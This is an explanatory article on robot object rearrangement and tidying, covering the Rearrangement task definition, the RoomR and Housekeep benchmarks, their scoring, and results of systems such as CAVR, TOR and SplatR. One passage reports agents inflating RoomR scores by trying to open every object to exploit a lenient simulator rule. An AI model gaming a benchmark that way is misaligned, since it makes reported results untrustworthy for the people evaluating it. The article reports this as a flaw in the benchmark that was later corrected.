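# Object rearrangement and personalized tidying: learning where things belong and what to leave alone

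## What a tidying robot has to decide

Object rearrangement is a family of tasks in robotics and artificial intelligence in which a robot has to change a physical environment from one state to another. Examples include setting a table, restocking a shop shelf, and tidying a home. People who ask for a tidy room rarely say which objects to move or where each one should go, so the robot has to work out both.

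Robots have begun to face this problem in real homes. *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison* (Bernard, 2026) reports that Figure AI's humanoid robots cleaned 30 San Francisco homes they had no prior knowledge of, using Helix 2.5, a control model the company presented in September 2026. Experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* say wider adoption will still take years. Although a robot may well recognize a mug in an unfamiliar house, it cannot know on arrival that the household keeps its mugs on hooks, or that the one by the armchair is still in use.

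### The task in formal terms

*Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of the task, which it proposed as a common test for embodied AI, the study of systems that perceive and act through a physical or simulated body. The robot starts from the arrangement it finds, the initial state $s_0$, and succeeds if it reaches any arrangement in a set of goal states, $S^*$. It receives a goal specification, $g$, which is information about the goal, such as a photograph or a sentence. The robot works only from $g$ and its sensor readings, with no direct access to the true positions of objects or to $S^*$. The designer of an experiment typically knows $S^*$ and uses it for scoring.

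A state in this scheme lists the position and orientation of every rigid part in the scene. With $n$ parts, the space of states is the product $S_1 \times S_2 \times \dots \times S_n$, where $S_i$ contains every position and orientation that part $i$ could have. Batra and colleagues suggest describing $S^*$ with predicates, statements that are true or false for a given state; $S^*$ contains the states in which all of them are true. They leave out changes to the objects themselves and anything soft or liquid, so folding towels and making a bed fall outside the framework. The definition is otherwise very general. Deitke, Batra and colleagues (2022) point out in *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* that it does not fix the environment, the robot's available actions, or how the states are specified.

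The definition makes $S^*$ a set, which matters for tidying because a room has many tidy arrangements. A clean mug, for example, may belong equally well in either of two cupboards. *RoboTidy* (2025), a benchmark for household tidying, reflects this by giving each object a list of acceptable containers, in order of priority where there are several.

The other is that $S^*$ protects only what its author put into it. If the only predicate is that the plate is on the table, a room with the plate on the table and a broken vase on the floor is a goal state. A requirement to leave things alone has to be added, either as extra conditions on $S^*$ or as a separate check, such as the "do no harm" test that Batra and colleagues add to their scoring.

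### Ways to specify a goal

Batra and colleagues distinguish five kinds of goal specification, which differ in convenience, precision, and how much a robot can learn from them about objects that the person setting the goal didn't consider.

A geometric goal specifies where each listed object should go, as coordinates for its center, a box it should occupy, or its full position and orientation. This is exact for those objects, but the list normally includes far fewer objects than the room contains. An image goal is a picture of the room as it should be. It is easy to take and covers everything in view, including objects the photographer never thought about. It doesn't show the inside of a closed drawer or the corner behind the camera, though a video from well-chosen viewpoints fills some of those gaps.

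A language goal is a description, such as an instruction to move the chair to the right of the sofa. Many arrangements satisfy that instruction, and far more satisfy "tidy the room". A predicate goal replaces the sentence with logical conditions that a program can check, such as `on(plate1, table1)`. People do not naturally talk this way, and Batra and colleagues see the format mainly as an interface between systems, into which software could translate a spoken request. The translation makes the stated conditions precise but adds no information about objects the speaker did not mention.

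The remaining kind is the experience goal, which nobody has to write down. The robot first spends a limited time in the room while it is in its goal state, and builds whatever internal record it can. Later it finds the room changed and has to restore it. Batra and colleagues describe this task as "make it like it was before", and give the example of a robot that has seen the kitchen clean and must restore it after a messy session of cooking. The RoomR benchmark tests this with a tour of the room followed by a restoration.

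An experience goal is unusual because the robot can decide both what to move and where to put it by comparing the room with its memory of the desired state. An object that is no longer where the robot remembers it is a candidate for moving back to that place, and an unchanged object stays. This works only if the room really was in the desired state when the robot saw it and every later difference is unwanted. A lamp the family bought last week has no remembered place, and a board game somebody has just set out looks exactly like a mess. As a partial remedy, Batra and colleagues suggest letting the robot also experience the room in states that are not goals, so that it can learn which features of the arrangement matter.

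Often the robot has none of these kinds of specification. Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022), who introduced the simulated tidying benchmark *Housekeep*, observe that defining the goal for a messy house would mean writing a rule for where every object can or cannot go. Their robot gets no such rules and has to infer the goal.

### Selection and destination

To infer the goal, the robot has to make two decisions. The first, *selection*, is whether a given object should move at all. The second, *destination*, is where a selected object should go. The destination is a receptacle, meaning a surface or container that can hold an object, such as a shelf, drawer or counter. Kant and colleagues use "receptacle" more narrowly, for flat horizontal surfaces. They add that the room matters, since a fruit basket suits a kitchen counter but not a bathroom counter.

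Some systems make the two decisions separately. *TIDEE* (2022), a system for tidying simulated rooms, uses a remote control as an example. The robot should first recognize that the remote is out of place and then infer where it could plausibly go. Other systems merge the decisions. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) prompts a model with a log of a household's day and requests up to ten relocations to perform right away, each naming an object and a destination. The model still selects which objects to move, but only implicitly, by listing some and not others.

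The word "should" can also cover more than one question. *MessyNav* (2026), a paper on robots that clear a path through clutter, uses a prompt that separates whether the robot *can* move an object from whether it *should*. In that prompt, "should" refers to the risk of damage and spills. An object can pass that check and still be where its owner wants it.

For any object, selection has four possible outcomes.

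| | Robot moves the object | Robot leaves the object |
|---|---|---|
| **Object is misplaced** | Misplaced and moved: selection was right, and the result now depends on the destination | Misplaced and missed: the mess remains |
| **Object is correctly placed** | Correct and disturbed: the robot has made the room worse | Correct and left: selection was right, and nothing visible happens |

A disturbance is a change the robot makes to an object that should have stayed as it was. Missing a misplaced object does little harm, since somebody can still pick it up. The harm from disturbances varies more. Moving a vase half a meter hardly matters, while throwing out a receipt somebody needed may be impossible to undo.

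An invented living room illustrates the outcomes. It holds ten movable objects, four misplaced and six already where they belong. These numbers are within the ranges used by Kant and colleagues, whose episodes contain seven to ten objects with three to five misplaced.

| Object | Where the robot finds it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Used mug | Floor beside the sofa | Move to the kitchen sink |
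| TV remote | Windowsill | Move to the TV stand |
| Shoe | Under the table | Move to the shoe rack |
| Novel | Sofa | Move to the bookshelf |
| Vase | Sideboard | Leave |
| Dictionary | Bookshelf | Leave |
| Blanket | Folded over the sofa arm | Leave |
| Reading glasses | Side table | Leave |
| Phone | Charging on the sideboard | Leave |
| Half-finished jigsaw | Table | Leave |

The jigsaw counts as one object, although it consists of several hundred loose pieces and looks more like clutter to a camera than any other object in the room. Suppose a robot takes the mug to the sink, the remote to the TV stand and the novel to the bookshelf, but overlooks the shoe. It also sweeps the jigsaw into its box, undoing several evenings of someone's work, and puts the box in the games cupboard. Most people would say a jigsaw belongs there, so all four objects the robot moved went to sensible places, and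 it would get full marks on a test that checked only destinations. On selection, it correctly moved three misplaced objects and left five correctly placed ones alone, but it missed the shoe and disturbed the jigsaw.

### Why good destinations do not guarantee good selection

A robot needs to know more than the best destination for each object to select which ones to move. If it moved everything that wasn't in its best place, and it ranked a drawer as the best place for reading glasses, it would move the glasses in the living room off the side table, even though the side table is a perfectly acceptable place for them.

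The obvious fix is to score the object's current place and move the object only if the score falls below a threshold. Kant and colleagues do this, choosing the threshold that best separates correct from incorrect placements on a set of validation episodes. This is harder than choosing a destination, which only requires a good receptacle to score highest. To decide whether to move an object, the robot needs the current receptacle's score to fall on the right side of the same threshold for every object in the house, and a model that ranks receptacles decently can still do this poorly.

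The results of Kant and colleagues are consistent with that worry. Their language-model ranker scored 0.81 at ordering the receptacles within a given room for unfamiliar types of object, where 1 is perfect and random ordering scored 0.46. It scored lower, 0.65, at choosing the room. When the robot used this ranker with a complete map of the house, it finished with every object correctly placed in only 2% of episodes with unfamiliar objects and 4% with familiar ones. An episode needs about four successful moves on average, and the researchers attribute the low percentages largely to compounding mistakes. Because those percentages mix several kinds of error, traces of individual episodes give clearer evidence of how well the robot chose which objects to move. These traces come from runs in which it had to explore for itself. In about a quarter of the sampled episodes in one house, it saw all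 the misplaced objects but never moved anything. In others, it moved several objects that were already in acceptable places, without having found a single misplaced one.

This problem is worse in a real home, where most things are usually in place. If a house has 300 movable objects, 10 of them misplaced, and a robot judges both misplaced and correctly placed objects with 95% accuracy, it will pick out nine or ten of the misplaced objects but also disturb fourteen or fifteen of the other 290. In the ten-object living room, the same error rate leads to a disturbance in roughly one visit out of four, so test scenes in which nearly half the objects are misplaced probably make selection look safer than it is.

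Recent systems still struggle to identify what needs attention. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this separately from carrying and placing. The robot receives a written household memory of preferences, routines and storage arrangements, and must touch the objects that need handling. If $N$ objects need handling, it may touch at most $N+2$ different objects, so it can't simply touch everything. The best system, which pairs OpenAI's Codex coding agent with a learned control policy, reached 37% of the targets. No learned policy reached even 2% on its own. The robot also has to explore the house and steer its gripper to each object, so these scores understate how often it judged correctly. Still, being told the storage arrangements was clearly not enough for it to do the task well.

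A further difficulty is that the two decisions rest on different evidence. A robot can infer a good deal about where an object belongs from its category, but whether to move it often depends on the object's state or on what somebody is doing with it. In the household log in *Robots That Take Initiative*, a chessboard and a deck of cards leave the bookshelf for the table at 18:00 and go back at 19:00. At 18:30 the chessboard still belongs on the bookshelf, but a robot that put it there would very likely be interrupting a game. In a desk-cleaning episode from *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), the robot consults its cleaning rules before acting, because it reasons that seeing an object on a desk does not justify discarding it. It then bins an empty juice bottle and leaves a laptop and a charging power bank where they are.

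*Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) opens with the example closest to the jigsaw, a Lego sports car on a messy desk. Most people would know not to take the car apart when tidying the desk. Other objects are less clear-cut. Kwon and colleagues showed annotators photographs of 308 objects on real surfaces and had them choose the appropriate way to tidy each one. The annotators agreed only 67% of the time on average. The multiple-choice options may explain part of that disagreement, but some of it is surely real, because households differ and a robot can't tell what a cup's owner wants just by looking at the cup.

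In these cases, the robot lacks a restoration norm, a rule about the state a home should return to that covers where things belong and what to leave alone. Researchers have tried to derive such norms from memory of the same room, many people's answers about where things usually go, judgments about images, one person's examples, and the arrangement already in the room.

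## Restoring a room the robot has seen before

*Visual Room Rearrangement* (Weihs, Deitke and colleagues, 2021) introduced the RoomR benchmark, the main test of experience goals. It is built in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. The robot needs no general idea of what tidy means, because it only has to put everything back as it was.

### The walkthrough and the unshuffle

RoomR covers 120 rooms (30 each of kitchens, living rooms, bathrooms and bedrooms), with 50 rearrangements per room, or 6,000 in total. Weihs and colleagues train on 80 rooms and keep 20 for validation and 20 for testing, so in testing the robot has seen the room only during the tour at the start of the episode.

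In the first stage, the walkthrough, the robot enters the room in its goal state and has up to 250 actions to look around, but it can't move anything. While the robot is away, the software changes between one and five objects. Most are small things, such as a cup or a book, moved elsewhere in the room. At most one is a fixture, such as a fridge or drawer, opened or closed to a different degree. In the last stage, the unshuffle, the robot starts from the same spot and has to undo the changes. It isn't told which objects changed or how many, and it decides when to stop.

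This is the two-phase version of the task. In the easier one-phase version, the robot moves through two copies of the room in lockstep, one in the goal state and one shuffled. At every step it receives a picture from the same viewpoint in both copies, so it can find changes by comparing the two pictures. The two-phase version is more like coming back to a messy kitchen, because the robot has to rely on what it recorded earlier.

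### What counts as restored

The scoring tolerates small errors. A movable object counts as back in place if the box around it and the box around its goal position share at least half of the total volume they cover together. This rule ignores orientation, so a statue facing the wrong way can still pass. A broken object never matches. A door or drawer has to be within 0.2 of its goal on a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open).

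*Success* is 1 if every object in the room matches its goal state and 0 otherwise. *%FixedStrict* gives partial credit, but only to a robot that has done no damage. If $M_{\text{start}}$ is the set of misplaced objects at the start of the unshuffle and $M_{\text{end}}$ the set at the end, then

$$
\%\text{FixedStrict} =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } |M_{\text{end}} \setminus M_{\text{start}}| > 0 \\
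1 - \dfrac{|M_{\text{end}}|}{|M_{\text{start}}|} & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The set $M_{\text{end}} \setminus M_{\text{start}}$ contains the disturbed objects, which were right at the start and wrong at the end. In the invented living room described earlier, the robot dealt correctly with three of the four misplaced objects, which would earn 0.75, but it scores 0 because it also boxed up the jigsaw. A robot that never moved would also score 0. Researchers average the score over episodes and usually report it as a percentage.

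*Energy remaining* credits a robot for getting an object closer to its goal. A function $D$ gives each object a value between 0, if it matches its goal state, and 1. For a movable object whose box doesn't touch the goal box, $D$ rises from 0.5 to 1 as the gap grows to two meters, and then stays there. The score divides the total at the end by the total at the start:

$$
E = \frac{\sum_i D(s_i, s_i^*)}{\sum_i D(s_i^0, s_i^*)}
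$$

where $s_i^0$, $s_i$ and $s_i^*$ are the initial, final and goal states of object $i$. Doing nothing gives exactly 1. A value above 1 means that the room ended up further from the goal than it began.

Weihs and colleagues also count the *number of objects the robot changed*. They treat this number as a description of behavior, since moving nothing and moving many things at random are both poor strategies.

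Success, %FixedStrict and energy remaining all depend only on the final state, so they don't penalize a robot that lifts a vase by mistake and returns it to the same place.

### The first results

Weihs and colleagues trained their agents, the programs that control the simulated robot, in two ways. In reinforcement learning, an agent gained reward when its action lowered the room's energy and lost reward when its action raised it. In imitation learning, an agent copied a hand-written expert program that has access to every object's true position and repeatedly returns the nearest misplaced object to its goal. The two-phase agents learned the walkthrough by reinforcement and the unshuffle by imitation.

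The test results below are from 2021. The first two agents use the same image-processing network. The "semantic map" is an added component that records where each type of object is.

| Agent | Success (%) | %FixedStrict | Energy remaining | Objects changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-phase, reinforcement | 1.1 | 5.3 | 0.98 | 0.3 |
| One-phase, imitation | 2.8 | 6.3 | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| One-phase, imitation, semantic map | 3.2 | 8.9 | 1.04 | 1.0 |
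| Two-phase | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.12 | 0.4 |
| Two-phase, semantic map | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.10 | 0.4 |
| Heuristic expert | 83.4 | 91.2 | 0.09 | 2.3 |

The expert doesn't have to see or remember anything, so comparing it directly with the learned agents isn't fair. But its score of 91.2 shows that the available actions are enough to restore nearly every room, so the learned agents' failures must come mostly from perception, memory and decisions.

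Every agent that learned the unshuffle by imitation finished with an average energy above 1. On this measure, their mistakes outweighed their repairs, and they left rooms further from the goal than they found them. They didn't necessarily make most rooms worse, because the figure is an average of ratios. In an episode that starts with one object slightly out of place, a single mistake can multiply the energy several times over.

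The reinforcement-learned agents stayed just below 1, largely by doing very little. The one in the table changed an object in roughly one episode out of three at most. Weihs and colleagues observe that these agents generally put objects in the right place when they moved them. The imitation agent with the same image-processing network changed three times as many objects but scored only one point higher on %FixedStrict, so much of its extra activity was useless or harmful. Still, the reinforcement-learned agents' restraint hardly counts as good selection, because they left nearly all the misplaced objects alone along with the correctly placed ones.

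Weihs and colleagues attribute the gap between the one-phase and two-phase results mainly to learning difficulties and incomplete exploration during the walkthrough. If the robot never looked at the windowsill during the walkthrough, it cannot tell whether the remote control now on it has moved.

### Help from the simulator

RoomR's simulator doesn't require the robot to open or place objects precisely, which affects what the robot can disturb. When the robot tries to open a nearby fridge, the simulator sets the fridge's openness to the goal value if the two differ, and otherwise does nothing. When the robot places an object, the simulator puts it exactly in its goal position if that position is visible and within 1.5 meters. Otherwise, it drops the object on a nearby surface. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) kept the placing rule when it ran a public challenge based on RoomR in 2022.

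These rules give the simulated robot two safeguards that a real robot lacks. It cannot disturb a correctly closed cupboard by trying to open it. If it picks up a vase that was already in the right place, it can usually undo the mistake by letting go on the spot, because the simulator will return the vase to its goal position.

The opening rule also let a robot raise its score by trying to open every object it came across. Ai2 acknowledged in its notes on the 2023 version of the challenge that there had been "no downside" to doing this. *SplatR* (Arjun P S, Melnik and Nandi, 2024) lists the tidying system TIDEE, in the simplified form that its developers ran on RoomR, at 11.6 %FixedStrict without this trick and 28.9 with it. The 2023 version changed the opening rule and introduced a new set of episodes.

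### Comparing two records of the room

Most later systems split the task into steps instead of training one network to do everything. They record the room during the walkthrough and again during the unshuffle, find the differences, and use ordinary route planning to carry objects back. The systems vary mainly in what they record.

In *A Simple Approach for Visual Rearrangement* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2022), the robot builds two semantic 3D maps of the room, one before objects are moved and one after. Each map divides the room into cubes five centimeters wide, and an off-the-shelf image-recognition model estimates which type of object occupies each cube. Touching cubes with the same label form an object. The system then pairs objects of the same type across the two maps, choosing the pairing with the smallest total difference in average color. If paired objects are more than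 five centimeters apart, the robot treats the object as moved and carries it back.

This system reached 16.6 %FixedStrict on the two-phase test set, where an agent like those of 2021 scored 0.5. When Trabucco and colleagues replaced the recognition model's predictions with the true labels, the score rose to 59.3. Also telling the robot where to search raised it only to 59.5. With both kinds of help, most failures occurred because the robot couldn't get an object back into place, even though it had correctly identified which objects to move.

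A scene graph is a more abstract record, in which each node represents an object and each link represents a spatial relationship between two objects. *Continuous Scene Representations* (CSR) compares these graphs and scored 1.9 in tests by Trabucco and colleagues. One reason for the low score is that CSR does not try to correct doors and drawers (Gadre 2022), although its scores include the episodes that require it. Perception was a bigger obstacle. CSR scored 27.0 when it was given a route past every changed object, the true object labels, and the correct pairing of objects between the two visits. Trabucco and colleagues suspect that it also helps to know an object's exact position, which their map stores directly.

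Both methods depend on naming objects correctly. Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Category Agnostic Model for Visual Rearrangment*, argue that restoration does not require names, since the aim is only to return the room to its earlier state. Their system, CAVR, retraces its walkthrough route as closely as it can and compares the depth readings from matching viewpoints. If a point is now further away, something has probably gone from that spot, and if it is closer, something has probably appeared. CAVR groups these points into objects and pairs each disappearance with the appearance that looks most like it. They reported 33.1 %FixedStrict for CAVR.

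Retracing a route exactly is difficult in a cluttered room. SplatR, built by Arjun P S and colleagues, avoids the need to do so by using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, colored blobs fitted to photographs. A computer can render these blobs from viewpoints the camera never visited, so the robot can generate a picture of how the room used to look from wherever it stands during the unshuffle. It compares that picture with its current view patch by patch, using features from a general-purpose vision model because the rendered image never matches a real one pixel for pixel.

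SplatR scored 36.4, but on only 26 randomly chosen episodes, compared with 1,000 for the other systems. Its 3.9% success rate means that it fully restored one room. It does not handle opening and closing, so it could not succeed in any episode that required either.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Trial-Oriented Visual Rearrangement*, extended the point-cloud comparison with trial and error. Their system, TOR, knows where the room differs from the record but not always what to do about it. A bulge in the depth readings could be a drawer that needs closing or a box that needs moving. TOR therefore ranks the possible actions, tries the best one, and counts the points that still differ from the goal. If $\Delta P_t$ is the set of differing points at time $t$, the action was useful when

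$$
\lVert \Delta P_t \rVert - \lVert \Delta P_{t+1} \rVert > \tau
$$

with the threshold $\tau$ set at 50 points. Otherwise the robot tries the next action on its list.

TOR scored 40.6 %FixedStrict and fully restored 18.5% of the test rooms. When it could not retry after a failure, its %FixedStrict fell to 31.5. It needed 1.33 attempts on average. A failed attempt wastes a little time in simulation, but in a home the robot could pull on something that isn't meant to open.

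Qi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Rearrangement from A Diffusion Perspective*, concentrate on working out which object went where. Their system represents each changed object by an average position and a spread, and treats the shuffle as a gradual, noisy drift from the goal arrangement $x_0$ to the shuffled arrangement $x_T$. The state at an intermediate time $t$ follows

$$
x_t \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\left(1-\tfrac{t}{T}\right)x_0 + \tfrac{t}{T}\,x_T,\; \tfrac{t(T-t)}{T}\,I\right)
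$$

so the uncertainty is largest halfway and disappears at both ends. A neural network learns to run this drift backward in small steps, which yields a target for each object. The system scored 38.8 %FixedStrict with 17.8% success. When Qi and colleagues substituted a standard matching algorithm for the network, %FixedStrict dropped to 29.7.

| System | Source | What it compares | %FixedStrict | Success (%) |
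|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSR | Gadre | Scene graphs | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Semantic maps | Trabucco and colleagues | Labeled 3D grids | 16.6 | 4.7 |
| CAVR (2024) | Liu and colleagues | Point clouds | 33.1 | 14.2 |
| SplatR (26 episodes) | Arjun P S and colleagues | Rendered and real images | 36.4 | 3.9 |
| TOR (2025) | Liu and colleagues | Point clouds, with trials | 40.6 | 18.5 |
| Diffusion model | Qi and colleagues | Point clouds, as distributions | 38.8 | 17.8 |

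The scores in this table do not form a strict ranking. TOR retested older systems on the 2023 data, with the opening rule corrected. CAVR fell from 33.1 to 24.2 and the semantic maps from 16.6 to 9.5. TIDEE, which had scored 28.9 with the open-everything trick, fell to 7.1. Some of these drops may come from the new episodes, which require interaction with more objects, but TIDEE's drop was the largest, which suggests that the trick had inflated its earlier score.

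Qi and colleagues do not compare their system with TOR, and they list CAVR at its older score of 33.1. In their respective papers, TOR leads CAVR by 16.4 points and the diffusion model leads it by 5.7. TOR therefore looks stronger, but only a test of both on the same episodes could confirm this. Whichever is stronger, progress since 2021 is considerable, but the robot still fails to restore the whole room in more than four out of five episodes.

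Larger homes are harder to restore. The system's %FixedStrict was 27.1 on a set of multi-room homes that the TOR team built, and Qi and colleagues report 24.7 on their own multi-room set.

### How perception errors become disturbances

In all these map-comparison systems, the robot leaves an object alone because it has detected no difference. It does not separately judge whether the object matters to anyone or whether moving it would be risky. If the robot mistakenly detects a change, it will normally act on it.

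A robot can wrongly detect a change for many reasons. Its recognition model may label a bowl as a cup on the second visit. The matching step may swap the identities of two similar objects. Gaussian splatting tends to render plain walls and mirrors with flaws that look like changes, so SplatR needs an extra filter to discard them.

Trabucco and colleagues found that their system misplaced fewer objects that had been correct when it accepted only confident detections. It also misplaced fewer when it had less time to explore, since a robot that has mapped fewer objects has fewer chances to detect a difference that isn't there. Moving the wrong object was their standard system's second most common reason for failure, after running out of time.

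RoomR's scoring heavily penalizes even rare errors. Its rooms contain about 16 objects the robot can pick up, and the 2022 test episodes change three of them on average, so about 13 should stay put. At the 5% error rate assumed earlier for the living room, a robot would wrongly choose to move at least one of the 13 in almost half of all episodes. Unless it happens to put that object back where it was, its %FixedStrict for the episode is zero, however well it handled the other objects.

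Newer systems seem to make fewer such errors. The TOR team reports that undetected changes are now the system's main cause of failure. Arjun P S and colleagues point out that SplatR's %FixedStrict is only slightly below the 38.9 it would have been without the penalty for disturbances, and infer that the robot rarely moved things needlessly. The inference is reasonable but incomplete, because an episode in which the robot repaired nothing and disturbed three objects scores zero with or without the penalty.

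Planning the moves is a much smaller obstacle when the positions of objects are known. *VARP* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that receives the current and goal positions of cylinders in a cabinet. Some cylinders block others, so the planner must often move one out of the way temporarily. It reaches the goal arrangement in 98.3% of its tests. A cabinet of cylinders is far simpler than a kitchen, but the result fits with the expert's 91.2 on RoomR and with the large gain Trabucco and colleagues got from true labels.

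### Random goals

Even a perfect RoomR score would not show that a robot had learned where things belong, because the goals are random. To create an episode, the software scatters the room's movable objects, moves the chosen objects to arbitrary places, and saves the result as the goal. It then moves the same objects again to create the mess. Both arrangements come from the same random process, so swapping them would give an equally valid episode.

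The goal positions can be odd. In one failure that Trabucco and colleagues illustrate, the robot correctly noticed that a roll of toilet paper had moved, but put it on the edge of the bathtub instead of returning it to its goal position on the floor. A person who had never seen the room would probably have hung it on the holder and failed as well.

This is good design for a test of memory, because if every mug's goal were a kitchen cupboard, a robot could score well without remembering anything. But it leaves general knowledge about households almost no role in choosing a destination. CAVR and TOR can restore a mug without classifying it as a mug. Such knowledge does help in deciding where to look. A search strategy trained on the usual locations of changed objects raised the semantic-map system's score from 15.1 to 16.6.

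The same limit applies to selection. RoomR's robots learn to detect change, and the benchmark defines every change as unwanted. The multi-room tests for TOR sometimes add an object that was absent during the walkthrough, which the robot is supposed to identify and remove. The TOR paper gives the example of empty bottles that somebody has left behind. TOR looks for a new shape that matches nothing missing from the remembered room and favors throwing it out, so it could treat a lamp the family bought last week the same way as an empty bottle.

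## Learning common placements from many people's answers

In RoomR, the robot has a memory of one particular room and needs almost no general knowledge about homes. Housekeep, the benchmark by Kant and colleagues, tests that general knowledge. The robot enters a simulated house it has never seen, with no record of an earlier state and no instructions, and has to work out which objects are out of place and where they should go. An object counts as correctly placed if most of the people surveyed about it said so.

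### The survey

Kant and colleagues recruited 372 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them questions covering 268 object categories and 17 room types. Each question showed an object, such as a salt shaker, and the receptacles in one room, such as a kitchen. The participant sorted the receptacles into three columns. "Before" was for places where people commonly leave the object in a messy house, "After" for places where they would keep it in a clean house, and "Implausible" for places where it would be unlikely to turn up in any house. Participants also ranked the receptacles in the first two columns from best to worst.

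In the sample answer for the salt shaker, the counter and a cabinet are correct, the table is a likely place to misplace it, and the sink is implausible. Ten people answered for each combination of object and room, which produced about 45,000 sets of answers and took 1,633 hours.

The wording limits what a robot can learn from these answers. Participants considered one room at a time, so they never chose between rooms. The instructions told them to assume that the object was clean or fresh, which makes the sink an unlikely place for a plate. Each receptacle could go in only one column, so someone who thought the kitchen table was both a common place to leave the salt and a good place to keep it had to pick one.

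### From answers to labels

For an object $o$ and a receptacle $r$ in a given room, let $c_{or}$ be the share of participants who put the receptacle under After, and $m_{or}$ the share who put it under Before. Kant and colleagues label the placement correct if $c_{or} > 0.5$ and misplaced if $m_{or} > 0.5$. With ten answers, either label requires at least six votes.

Every object starts an episode in a place with one of these two labels, never in a place that split opinion. This makes choosing which objects to move easier than in a real home, where many objects sit in places that some people would call tidy and others wouldn't. The robot can still carry an object to a contested place, but the benchmark does not count the object as correctly placed, even if five of the ten participants would keep it there.

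Participants often disagreed. Kant and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

$$
\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}
$$

where $\bar{P}$ is how often pairs of participants gave the same answer and $\bar{P}_e$ is how often they would have done so by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. About 90% of the data falls in the ranges conventionally called fair (0.21 to 0.40) and moderate (0.41 to 0.60). Even this is flattering, because the researchers calculated it from the eight most consistent of each ten answers. Agreement was higher for tools, stationery and sports equipment, and lower for fruit, medicine and packaged food, which people keep in cabinets, on shelves, on counters or in the fridge.

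Kant and colleagues describe the result as high-quality ground truth that most annotators agree on. This fairly describes majority opinion, but the majorities are small. When a robot with access to the true labels placed every object correctly, only 65% of participants on average agreed with its placements. Since a correct placement needs at least 60% agreement, many of these placements must have only just passed.

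Majority voting counts a minority's habit as an error. Suppose six out of ten people keep bread on the counter, while the other four keep it in a cupboard and regard bread on the counter as clutter. The counter becomes the correct answer, so a robot that put the bread in the cupboard would be marked wrong, even though four of the ten people would be pleased. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how researchers label data, criticizes majority voting for treating such disagreement as noise. The review focuses mainly on tasks like judging whether a text is toxic, where outvoting a minority can do more harm than it does in tidying, but majority voting discards the minority's answers in both cases.

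One alternative is to keep the whole distribution of answers, called a soft label. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which treats pooling labels as a kind of voting problem, describes soft labels as particularly natural when the right answer depends on people's own experience. Housekeep includes a soft score of this kind, which records disagreement, but a robot still maximizes the score by putting every object in its most popular place. The soft score therefore doesn't make the robot any better for households with unusual habits.

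### How the planner uses the answers

The robot in Kant and colleagues' baseline system explores for 16 steps, scores the objects and receptacles it has found, carries out every planned move, and then explores again. The simulator gives it the category of everything in view, which object rests on which receptacle, and which room each receptacle is in. The robot therefore has little perception to do, whereas perception is the main obstacle in RoomR. Its results depend mostly on how well it explores and judges where objects belong.

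To judge a placement, the system estimates how likely each receptacle and room are for a given object, and splits the estimate in two:

$$
P(\text{receptacle}, \text{room} \mid \text{object}) = P(\text{room} \mid \text{object}) \times P(\text{receptacle} \mid \text{object}, \text{room})
$$

Both parts start from RoBERTa, a language model that is small by current standards, with 125 million parameters. RoBERTa converts a phrase such as "salt shaker in kitchen" into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures some of its meaning. A small neural network, trained on the survey, then adjusts the embeddings so that phrases that belong together are close together. For receptacles, it learns to match each object and room with the receptacle that participants ranked best on average. For rooms, it learns to match each object with every room that contains at least one correct receptacle.

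Training on the survey answers greatly improved the ordering of receptacles. Kant and colleagues also tried RoBERTa without this training, by having it fill in the blank in sentences like "in the kitchen, usually you put the salt shaker on ...". On unfamiliar objects it scored 0.42 at ordering receptacles, slightly worse than random ordering, while the trained version scored 0.81. Training helped much less with rooms. Random ordering already scores 0.59 there, because most objects have an acceptable place in many rooms, and the trained ranker scored only 0.65 on unfamiliar objects. This weakness affects every destination, because the planner ranks the rooms first and then the receptacles within each room.

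Selection uses only the receptacle part. If $s(r \mid o, \text{room})$ is the score of the receptacle where the robot finds the object, the object counts as misplaced when

$$
s(r \mid o, \text{room}) < s_L
$$

where $s_L$ is one fixed number for all objects, rooms and houses. The whole selection decision rests on this comparison. Once the robot knows of a better place, nothing else can stop it from moving an object that falls below the threshold, and nothing can make it move an object that scores above. The room score has no influence either. A lunch bag on a garage shelf could pass because a shelf is a sensible place for a lunch bag within a garage, even if nearly everyone keeps theirs in the kitchen.

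Kant and colleagues choose $s_L$ by trying many values on the validation episodes and keeping the one with the highest F1 score:

$$
F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}
$$

If "correct" is the positive class, $TP$ counts correct places that the system accepts, $FP$ counts wrong places that it accepts, and $FN$ counts correct places that it rejects. A false positive leaves a misplaced object where it is, while a false negative makes the robot move an object that was already in a correct place. F1 weighs these two errors equally, but few owners would.

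The threshold also doesn't account for how tidy homes usually are. Most receptacles in a house are wrong for any given object, but the one it is already on is usually right, because people put most things away. A system that uses a threshold tuned to sort candidate receptacles into right and wrong would therefore probably move too many objects in an ordinary home.

### Scores and results

Housekeep's main scores depend on where each object ends up. Let $\Phi(o)$ be the final receptacle of object $o$, and let $A$ be the set of objects that were misplaced at the start or that the robot picked up at any point.

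*Episode success* is 1 if every object in the house, including those that were correct from the start, ends in a correct place, and 0 otherwise. *Object success* is the share of objects in $A$ that end in a correct place:

$$
OS = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{o \in A} \mathbf{1}\left[c_{o,\Phi(o)} > 0.5\right]
$$

*Soft object success* replaces the yes-or-no test with the share of participants who agree:

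$$
SOS = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{o \in A} c_{o,\Phi(o)}
$$

*Pick-and-place efficiency* covers only the objects the robot handled. For each object that ends in a correct place, the score is the minimum number of pickups and placements needed divided by the number the robot made. An object scores 0 if it ends in a wrong place or never needed moving.

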